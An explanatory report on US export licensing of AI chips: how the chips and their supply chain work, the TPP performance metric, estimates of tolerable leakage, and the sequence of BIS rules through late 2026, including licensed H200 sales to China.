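# Enforcing AI Chip Licenses Through Supply Chokepoints

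## AI chips, their supply chain and export licenses

AI chips are processors for training and running AI models in data centers. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model does well on example data. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, and a modern AI chip does hundreds of trillions of these operations per second. Other chips are usually compared with the H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

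The US government restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022 and has repeatedly revised and extended the rules since, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The rules require sellers to get a license, meaning government permission, before sending certain chips to certain buyers.

A single AI chip can cost about $40,000 and is easy to resell, so border checks would probably not be enough to enforce export licenses. But AI chips are extremely hard to make. Every advanced one depends on a handful of firms that supply the lithography machines, processors, memory and packaging, and a government with power over those firms might be able to decide who gets chips. It is unclear whether a licensing regime can work that way, and how much computing power would still reach the users it is meant to exclude. Most of the evidence comes from US export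 controls on China.

### The parts of an AI chip

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, notes that "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, properly called a die, or the complete packaged device that goes into a server. Buyers of AI chips get the packaged device, which has three main parts.

The processor die, also called the logic die, does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, stores the numbers that the processor works on and moves them in and out. Memory makers build HBM by stacking memory dies, which fits more capacity into a small area. The package holds the processor and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a flat piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. The interposer's thousands of short connections carry far more data per second than connections to memory elsewhere on a circuit board could.

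An AI chip needs a good processor, good memory and good packaging. If the memory is slow, the processor sits idle waiting for data. Packaging matters more with each generation because manufacturers cannot make a single processor die much larger than about 850 square millimeters. Designers get around this limit by putting several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, join two large processor dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

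### From design to data center

An H100 begins as a set of files that describe each layer of its circuit. Nvidia's engineers create these files with electronic design software, mostly from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia owns no chip factories, and neither do AMD, Google or Amazon, the other large American designers of AI chips.

Lithography turns those files into patterns on silicon. A lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned mask onto a wafer, a thin silicon disk with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch away or deposit material, and the process repeats for dozens of layers. The finest layers of an advanced chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are older and print coarser features. ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon sell them.

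ASML's customers are foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the foundry for the H100. It makes the chip's processor die, which has 80 billion transistors, on a process called 4N, according to *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a guide from Spheron, which rents out computing power. China's leading foundry is SMIC.

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, which deliver it as finished stacks. TSMC then does most of the advanced packaging too, joining processor and memory using CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats processor wafers, HBM and CoWoS packaging as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production, and all three have been in tight supply since 2023.

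After packaging, many more firms are involved. Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Super Micro mount the chips, often eight to a machine, together with ordinary processors, networking equipment and cooling. Large customers may buy directly from a server maker, while smaller ones tend to buy through distributors such as TD Synnex or resellers further down the supply chain. The servers then go to a data center, whose operator may be a large company like Microsoft that uses many of the chips itself, or a smaller cloud company like Megaspeed in Singapore that rents computing power to others.

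An H100 can go through all these steps without entering the United States. TSMC can make and package it in Taiwan, a server maker can install it there, and the server can go directly to Singapore. Any American license requirement for that sale has to apply to shipments between two foreign countries.

### What a license is

A license is government permission for a specific export, re-export, transfer or use of a controlled item. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) oversees these licenses and writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations.

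The firm that wants to ship the chips normally applies for the license. For most AI chips, the application must include a purchase order and the total computing power of the shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security generally licenses no more than the quantity on the order. The agency considers the item, its intended use and the reliability of each party, including any intelligence it has about them. It may send someone to check on the recipient before it decides. If the recipient or its government blocks the check, the agency takes that refusal into account.

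The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review any license application submitted to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), under the procedure in the bureau's *Part 750*. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, with reasons. If it does not respond, BIS may assume it has no objection. When the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee, whose chair decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a second committee, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The whole process is limited to 90 days, excluding pauses for reasons such as checks on the recipient and requests to the applicant for more information.

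The resulting license covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and is subject to any conditions that BIS attaches. It is void from the start if the applicant lied or concealed a material fact.

A license requirement can be close to a ban or can allow many sales, depending on how BIS reviews applications. For some buyers BIS starts from a presumption of denial, and for others it decides case by case. In January 2026 it moved from the first policy to the second for sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rule's text in the Federal Register sets detailed conditions for case-by-case review, including that shipments of a product to China and Macau be limited to half the quantity that goes to US customers and that the recipient screen out unauthorized remote users. Case-by-case review can still lead to approvals on a large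 scale. Reuters reports that the government approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, based on figures a congressional committee released in November 2026.

US law distinguishes three kinds of movement that can need a license, and the definitions of the Bureau of Industry and Security are broader than everyday usage:

- An **export** is a shipment out of the United States. A server that goes from California to Malaysia is an export.
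- A **re-export** is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. If the Malaysian buyer sends the server on to China, that is a re-export. So is the H100's journey from Taiwan to Singapore, provided that US law covers the chip at all.
- An **in-country transfer** is a change of user or of use within one foreign country. The Malaysian buyer makes one by selling the server to a neighbor, even if the server only crosses the street.

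A shipment that passes through Malaysia on its way to China counts as an export to China, so a stopover in a third country does not help the seller. The AI chip rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 applies to all three kinds of movement, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The third definition is broad because a change of use alone can meet it. If a foreign data center bought its chips lawfully and later starts renting a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies, the operator may then need permission under the November rule for chips that have not moved, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

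### Measuring computing power

Regulators who want to license only powerful chips need a number for power. The US rules use total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines in a technical note. In essence:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Short numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second, so counting operations alone would flatter chips that specialize in short numbers. Multiplying by bit length corrects for this. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. (4,800 is also one of the legal thresholds for control.)

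In calculating TPP, one multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations, as on most manufacturers' datasheets. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP applies. The figure must be for "dense" calculation, which does not skip zeros. Skipping them, known as sparsity, lets a manufacturer advertise a higher speed.

Nvidia's datasheet lists the most common version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, or about 989 trillion without it. Multiplying 989 by the bit length of 16 gives about 15,800. Using 8-bit numbers gives the same result because it doubles the speed and halves the bit length. The chip's 64-bit arithmetic would give only about 4,300, but only the highest value counts.

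A single chip's TPP is in the thousands, which makes totals for a whole country unwieldy, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI calculates H100e by dividing a chip's TPP by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. The table applies this to two newer chips, Nvidia's B300 and the Ascend 950DT from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, using Epoch AI's performance figures.

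| Chip | Trillion operations per second × bit length | TPP | H100e | Memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 989 × 16 | about 15,800 | 1 | 3.35 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 2,000 × 4 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 4 TB/s |
| B300 | 13,500 × 4 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 8 TB/s |

Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the processor, which is shown in the last column. The B300 has almost seven times the TPP of the Ascend but only twice its memory bandwidth, and the Ascend has more memory bandwidth than the H100.

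The better comparison depends on the task. When a model reads a long question, the work is mostly arithmetic, and TPP is a fair indication of speed. When it writes the answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and bandwidth often limits speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same kind of processor as the H100 but larger and faster memory, which makes it better at writing answers, an improvement that TPP does not reflect. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) equates 12 million TPP to about 750 chips, whether they are H100s or H200s.

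TPP also leaves out the links between chips, which matter because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together. Huawei makes up for some of its chips' weakness by linking more of them at high speed, with 384 in one of its systems against 72 in a comparable Nvidia rack. Nvidia's programming tools, however, are much more mature than Huawei's, so its customers get closer to the speed on the datasheet, and Epoch AI thinks H100-equivalents probably overstate what Huawei's chips achieve in practice.

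Both measures are therefore rough. They are accurate enough for checking whether one country has twenty times as much computing power as another, but much less reliable for deciding which of two similar chips is more useful for a given task.

### Two aims for a license

In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said US export licenses are meant to restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernizing its military. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the purpose more broadly, as sustaining the American lead in chips and AI while slowing China's development of competing capabilities.

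Licenses could also prevent anyone from doing a large training run without permission. Someone might want this if they worry that the most capable AI systems are dangerous no matter who builds them, and an international agreement to limit AI training would need something like it.

The two aims can be met with very different amounts of leakage, meaning controlled computing power that reaches barred users. Keeping a country behind requires holding down its share of the world's computing power, while preventing every unlicensed training run requires keeping the amount any one group has below a fixed limit, however many chips everyone else has. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100e in 2026. If 1% of this leaked to China, it would barely affect the American lead. But it would amount to 230,000 H100e, several times the tens of thousands of chips that a leading model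 requires. If one organization could gather and connect them, it could carry out the kind of training run that the second aim is meant to rule out.

Preventing unlicensed training runs would also require licenses that cover more than exports. Export rules do not apply to an American company that buys chips in Texas and trains a model there. A government would therefore have to license the use of chips at home as well, and persuade other governments to do the same. It would also have to account for chips sold before the rules began. In a race between countries, old chips matter less each year as the leader installs newer ones, but an H100 from 2022 still adds as much computing power to an unlicensed run as it did when it was new.

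## Why a few chokepoints might make licensing enforceable, and on what conditions

The case for enforcing licenses through the supply chain has four premises:

1. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialized chips.
2. Those chips pass through few hands.
3. A government that controls those hands can refuse supply.
4. A buyer whom it refuses cannot get enough chips any other way.

If all four are true, the government can make a few firms comply and get most of the effect of searching every shipping container and data center.

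### The argument, premise by premise

Training needs many chips because it involves so much arithmetic. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an H100 achieves about 30% of its rated speed during training. At that speed, one H100 would need more than 10,000 years to do 10²⁶ operations, and a cluster of 100,000 would need about 39 days.

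Some potentially dangerous AI takes far less computing to train than a leading general model. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under a thousandth as many operations. Barnett (2026) also points out in *The Closing Window* that a few chips can run a leading model once it is trained. Chip licenses might therefore stop someone from training a large general model, but they would do little against someone who has copied a finished one.

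Few companies can make advanced chips or the equipment for them because the work is so hard to learn. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the foundry market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. EUV lithography took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. A barred buyer would also find little spare capacity elsewhere. The think tank IFP reports that some customers in 2026 were offering double the regular price to secure wafers, memory or packaging. Every advanced chip needs all of these inputs, so a government with full control of just one can stop production. If the government cuts off several, the buyer has to replace them all.

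Sastry and colleagues list this concentration as one of four properties that make computing power easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Computing power is also detectable, because large clusters use a lot of space and electricity; excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it; and quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their performance. They rate computing power high on all four properties, but don't rate data, algorithms or human talent high on any.

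The claim that governments can turn such concentration into power comes from political science. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, partly because newcomers gain most by joining where everyone else already is. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over a hub can use it to cut off an adversary (the chokepoint effect) or to watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's prison design in which a few guards could see every inmate).

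One of their two main cases is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries the messages banks use to arrange payments. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States and its allies could obtain its information and shut banks out, as long as they agreed. On the internet, by contrast, the United States could collect information but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. A government therefore needs both a hub within reach and the laws and agencies that let it give that hub orders.

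A bank needs SWIFT for every payment, so losing access hurts it immediately and keeps hurting it. But a chip works for years without the factory that made it, so refusing to supply a buyer does nothing about chips the buyer already has or can get from another owner.

Licensing also has a different measure of success from weaponized interdependence, which *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A government can gain that advantage from a leaky cutoff if it still hurts the target, but a license requirement has to keep chips away from people without a license.

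Chips are easier to control than algorithms because they are physical objects. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm, since a published algorithm is easy to copy. An H100 can't be copied so easily, and only one group can use a given share of its computing power at a time. Large clusters are also hard to hide. By the figures Sastry and colleagues use, 100,000 H100s would draw about 128 megawatts before cooling, and only around 140 data centers worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. An operator could still put a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and finding a data center does not reveal what its chips are computing.

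### Six conditions

Smugglers will always move some chips, so the argument can only be that they will not move enough to matter. For that to be true, six conditions have to hold:

1. **The barred buyer has no substitute within the relevant time.** If another supplier can make comparable chips in two years, a refusal gains two years. After that, the licensing government has lost its leverage and its firms have lost a customer.
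2. **The government has legal power over the controlling firm.** Otherwise the firm can simply ship. Where the hubs are in several countries, as they are for chips, Farrell and Newman expect that governments may have to act together.
3. **The firm that could refuse knows who the true customer is.** This is awkward because the power to refuse is greatest at the start of the supply chain and knowledge of the customer is best at the end. TSMC knows that Nvidia ordered the wafers, but not who will run the chips three sales later. Without that knowledge, a front company can place an order that looks legitimate and nobody has a reason to turn it down.
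4. **The government can see what happens after the sale.** If it cannot, an honest-looking buyer can take delivery, pass every check and then resell the chips or rent them to someone who could not have bought them.
5. **Existing stocks are small.** If they are large, a barred group can assemble a cluster from chips that their owners bought before the rules began, and control over new production comes too late.
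6. **The government keeps the rule in place.** Chips sold during a lenient period stay with the buyer when the rule tightens. China had imported H20 chips equal to about 220,000 H100e before the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The department lifted the restriction again that July.

No government will know every customer or see every chip, so some computing power will escape licensing. A license can still serve its purpose if the total that escapes is small enough.

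### How much leakage is too much

Suppose that the purpose is to prevent any unlicensed cluster of 100,000 H100e. That was the size of the world's largest AI data center in September 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The leakage that a licensing regime can tolerate is then:

tolerable leakage = size of the forbidden cluster ÷ (world stock × share of leaked chips that one group can gather)

The world stock was about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, which puts 660,000 H100e at roughly 3% of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a slightly lower count of about 20 million sold, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. If one group can gather all the leaked chips, no more than 100,000 of the 22 million H100e, or about 0.45%, can leak to unpermitted users.

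Keeping a rival behind is much easier. Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the United States aims to have five times as much as China, China can have up to about 14% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. About another 9% of the world total, or 2 million H100 equivalents, could therefore leak to China before the American lead falls below five to one.

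The table shows how the limit changes with the assumptions.

| What the regime must prevent | World stock (H100e) | Leaked chips that one group can gather | Leakage must stay below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cluster of 100,000 H100e | 22 million | all | 0.45% |
| A cluster of 100,000 H100e | 22 million | one in ten | 4.5% |
| A cluster of 100,000 H100e | 45 million | all | 0.2% |
| A cluster of 11,000 H100e | 22 million | all | 0.05% |
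| A rival with over a fifth of the leader's computing power | 22 million | makes no difference | about 9% |

Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling to China, 3%, is thus more than six times the limit for preventing unlicensed clusters, but only a third of the limit for keeping a five-to-one lead. Rented chips also count toward the rival's total. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them, along with smuggled and Chinese-made chips, and puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100e, or an eighth of the world's computing power. That is close to the 14% ceiling, so a five-to-one lead may leave little room for further leakage.

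The stock will reach roughly the 45 million in the table if Nvidia produces the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects of it in 2026, even without counting other chipmakers. As the stock grows, a constant leakage rate lets through more chips. A rate of 0.45% would have limited unlicensed users to one cluster's worth of chips at the end of 2025, but would allow them two clusters' worth a year later.

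The cluster of 11,000 is included because a training run needs fewer chips if it can take longer. A group willing to wait a year can do 10²⁶ operations with about 11,000 H100s. If the aim is to prevent a training run of a given size, a limit of 100,000 H100e is too high unless inspectors would find a smaller cluster before it finished the run.

The assumption that leaked chips will be gathered in one place matters most, and it is hard to check. One Chinese vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Someone who wanted 100,000 would need several hundred such orders, plus the networking equipment and electricity to run the chips together. If most leakage happens through orders that small, the 0.45% limit is far too strict. But US prosecutors allege that a single front company bought $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI puts at about 141,000 H100e, and that most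 of them went on to China through brokers. A government that wanted the chips in one place could probably buy or requisition a large share of those that had reached its territory. Gathering may also become less necessary. Developers can already split some training across several data centers, and Barnett expects that better methods will make small, unmonitored clusters more useful for a large run.

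None of this matters much for keeping a rival behind, because even scattered chips can run models for customers and so add to the rival's computing power.

### Objections

Critics can object that the concentration is temporary and that using it hastens its end. Sastry and colleagues concede much of this, acknowledging that cutting China off from AI chips gives it a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. Farrell and Newman describe a precedent from before the First World War, when Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

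Each refusal to supply adds to the demand for alternatives, which gives governments a reason to refuse sparingly. However, new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, and Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A chokepoint that lasts ten years is enough for a government that wants a ten-year lead or time to negotiate a treaty, but not for one that wants a permanent ban.

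Developers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer chips, which could also weaken licensing. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects better algorithms and cheaper hardware together to make any costly AI capability about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will still need more computing power each year, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. The leading companies have behaved as if this were true. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

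This answer works if the aim is to stay ahead, but not if it is to keep everyone below some fixed level of danger, because the number of chips needed to reach that level keeps falling. Even at a threefold drop per year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years. The government would have to keep lowering its limit and watching smaller clusters.

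The hardest objection to answer seems to be that makers are much easier to control than owners. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold, and the chokepoints only help with new ones. Ownership is also concentrated, which helps somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government could start with those five companies, but the other 29% comes to more than 6 million H100 equivalents, enough for over 60 clusters of 100,000 each.

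Rapid growth in the supply of chips also helps. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so a regime that covered every chip sold from that January would have covered about two-thirds of all AI computing power by December. That might be enough to keep a rival behind, but the regime would still have missed about 7 million H100e from earlier years. Barnett warns that a large enough absolute quantity of untracked chips could undermine restraint, even if governments can easily track most of the world's computing power.

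## How US law reaches chips made abroad

US law can require a license to ship an H100 directly from Taiwan to Singapore, even if neither the shipper nor the buyer is American. The requirement depends on the tools used to make the chip and on the chip's performance, destination and buyer.

### From a factory in Taiwan to a license in Washington

US export rules cover goods in the United States and American-made goods anywhere. A chip made in Taiwan is neither, so the government relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends license requirements to goods that foreign firms make with US technology or equipment. The rule can cover a foreign chip if American technology or software was used directly to produce it, or if the factory's essential equipment is a product of American technology. The H100 meets both conditions, since Nvidia's engineers design it with American software and TSMC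 makes it partly on American machines. Practically every other advanced chip does too, because every leading foundry depends on American tools.

According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS widened the rule in 2020 to stop foreign foundries from making chips for a single company, Huawei. The October 2022 controls applied the same idea to advanced AI chips in general. The version for AI chips now covers every destination. BIS introduced that scope in a January 2025 rule and kept it when it repealed most of that rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

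BIS claims far more legal authority than it can enforce. In May 2025 the agency concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of US controls, and it warned that using them could also be a violation, even though the chips are Chinese. TSMC has strong reasons to obey BIS because it needs American tools and sells to American customers, but a Chinese data center that runs on Ascend chips would lose much less by disobeying.

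Once US law covers a chip, the seller has to classify it. Controlled goods have an Export Control Classification Number, and the one for advanced AI chips is 3A090. Computers and circuit boards that contain such chips come under 4A090, so a seller can't avoid the controls by putting the chips in a server. Some servers have a different number because of other features, such as encryption. They keep that number but get the suffix ".z", which brings them under the AI chip rules as well.

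The license requirement also depends on the chip's destination. The October 2022 rules applied to China, and BIS added Macau the following January. In October 2023 it extended the requirement to about 45 destinations, but not to Singapore. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) gives the full list. BIS applied a presumption of denial to China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of approval to most of the rest, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

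The buyer's ownership can also trigger a license requirement. Since November 17, 2023, a seller has needed a license to supply any company that is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the chips are going. Otherwise a Chinese company could have avoided the license requirement by buying chips through an office in Singapore.

Finally, the seller has to check the Entity List, BIS's list of companies and people that sellers need a license to supply. On November 23, 2026, BIS added the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Companies can avoid the list's restrictions by reorganizing. Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a Chinese government consortium in 2020 and reportedly moved some research teams there. BIS never listed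 Honor, so Honor could work with American suppliers again. BIS later wrote a rule to cover affiliates of listed companies automatically, but *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it for a year.

The table applies these tests to an H100 on its way from Taiwan to four possible buyers in Singapore.

| Buyer in Singapore | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
| --- | --- | --- |
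| Independent local cloud company | No license | License |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | License | License |
| Subsidiary of an American company | No license | No license, but the supplier reports monthly |
| Company on the Entity List | License | License |

A front company with a hidden Chinese owner would look like the buyer in the top row. Until November 2026, its supplier did not have to file a license application, so it had no occasion to give BIS the buyer's name. The supplier broke the law only if it had "knowledge" of the true customer. That standard includes some duty to look into warning signs, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it limits sellers' liability.

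### Designing chips to fall below the line

3A090 covers only chips above a performance threshold, and Nvidia has twice designed chips for China to stay just under it.

The October 2022 limit applied to chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 exceeded both thresholds, with a TPP of about 15,800 and links that run at 900 gigabytes per second. For China, Nvidia made the H800, which had the same arithmetic performance but was legal because its links ran at only 400 gigabytes per second. Buyers lost some speed when many chips worked together. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

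In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed from the test. It kept the TPP limit of 4,800 and added a new measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor dies in square millimeters

Density matters because a buyer can replace one large chip with several small ones. If Nvidia had cut the H100's design into quarters, each would have had a TPP of about 3,950, safely below 4,800. But each would also have had a quarter of the area, so the density would have stayed at about 19. The 2023 rule catches chips like these because it has two tiers, each with a density test:

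- **3A090.a** covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- **3A090.b** covers less powerful data center chips. They qualify with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

Nvidia responded with the H20, an H100 with much of its processor disabled. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025) reports that the H100 is up to 6.69 times as fast in the number formats that AI uses. That ratio implies a TPP of just under 2,370 for the H20. The disabled silicon still counted toward the die's area of 814 square millimeters, which kept the performance density low.

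| Chip | TPP | Link speed | Performance density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 19.4 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 GB/s | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The H20 stayed out of 3A090.b by little more than 1% on performance and about 9% on density. Because the rule no longer limited link speed, Nvidia could give the chip the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. The rule also didn't limit memory bandwidth, and the H20 has faster memory than the H100, so it is good at running trained models though slow at training them. BIS did require licenses for the H20 for a few months in 2025.

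Selling H800s and H20s while they were below the threshold neither broke nor evaded a rule, so those sales were not leakage. They do show that a fixed, public threshold has a drawback, because designers know exactly what they may build. BIS took a year to restrict the H800, and buyers kept the chips they had already bought.

John Moolenaar, who chairs a House of Representatives committee on China, proposed in 2025 that the limit instead stay slightly ahead of the best chip China can mass-produce. Chinese buyers would then gain little from American chips, and American firms could still compete for their orders. But the limit would rise as Chinese chips improved, which might suit a government that wants to preserve a lead but would not work for one that wants to cap the size of anyone's training runs.

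### The worldwide rule and its replacement

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS tried to close the gap for countries like Singapore by requiring licenses almost everywhere. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could receive unlimited chips, unless the buyer belonged to a company from a barred country. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial. Everyone else needed a license or an exception, and each of these countries had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100-equivalents. A country could get up to twice as much if it gave the US government satisfactory security commitments, and data centers that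 BIS had approved in advance could import chips under a general authorization.

Companies were supposed to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration did not formally repeal the rule, so for the next eighteen months the published regulations contained a worldwide license requirement that BIS was ignoring. Reuters reports that during this period data centers multiplied in places like Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power.

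The half-repeal also confused exporters about a restriction that was still in force. The license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China dated from 2023. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved it into the same provision as the new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide part, some exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that a seller still needed a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country. BIS added that, until further notice, the guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using chips they already had.

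In a July 2026 rule, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favorable country group and named companies there that could receive certain advanced chips without a license, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

The formal repeal came on November 19, 2026, with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It replaces the worldwide requirement with the earlier country lists, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old terms. The rule also restricts data centers that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, and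 it tightens the checks that foundries and packaging firms must make on chip designers.

For the five countries, the license requirement depends on the chip and the destination, regardless of the buyer's plans. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. Their suppliers must instead send BIS detailed monthly reports, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Either way, BIS now learns about sales it could previously miss altogether, which may prove as useful as the power to refuse them. However, the name on an application may still not be the real customer's. Owners of chips that were already in these countries also generally need a license to transfer them to someone else there, or to use them to supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

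BIS does not seem to have led the change. Its announcement (BIS, 2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale reads that wording as a sign of disagreement within the government.

### Licensed sales to China

The government was approving direct sales to China while it was deciding how to stop indirect ones. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to selected Chinese customers, with the US government receiving 25% of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. It made chips eligible for case-by-case review if their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

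The limits fit the chips the government had in mind. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, barely qualifies, while the H200 qualifies easily. Nvidia's B300, with a TPP of 54,000, is far too powerful to qualify. The rule also applies only to products already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to fit, as it had done with the H800 and H20.

An exporter has to meet several other conditions:

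- Sales to China and Macau may not delay any American customer's order or use foundry capacity needed for chips of similar or higher quality for American users.
- The product's total sales to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of its sales for use in the United States since its launch.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States.
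- The exporter must describe the recipient's physical security and list the remote users it expects from China and seven other places.
- A recipient that rents out computing power may not pass on models trained on the chips to users whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

The cap on sales becomes looser as American customers buy more. If they had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could sell 500,000 to China.

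Only exports from the United States qualify. A shipment from Taiwan straight to China still faces a presumption of denial, so an H200 has to enter the United States, be tested and then leave again. It incurs a 25% tariff on arrival. Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that this appears to be how the government collects its share of the revenue. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a statute bars BIS from charging for licenses, so an import duty was probably easier to defend in court.

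The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records on November 19, 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,000, about a quarter, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent got all 150,000 chips it wanted, while Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it had sought.

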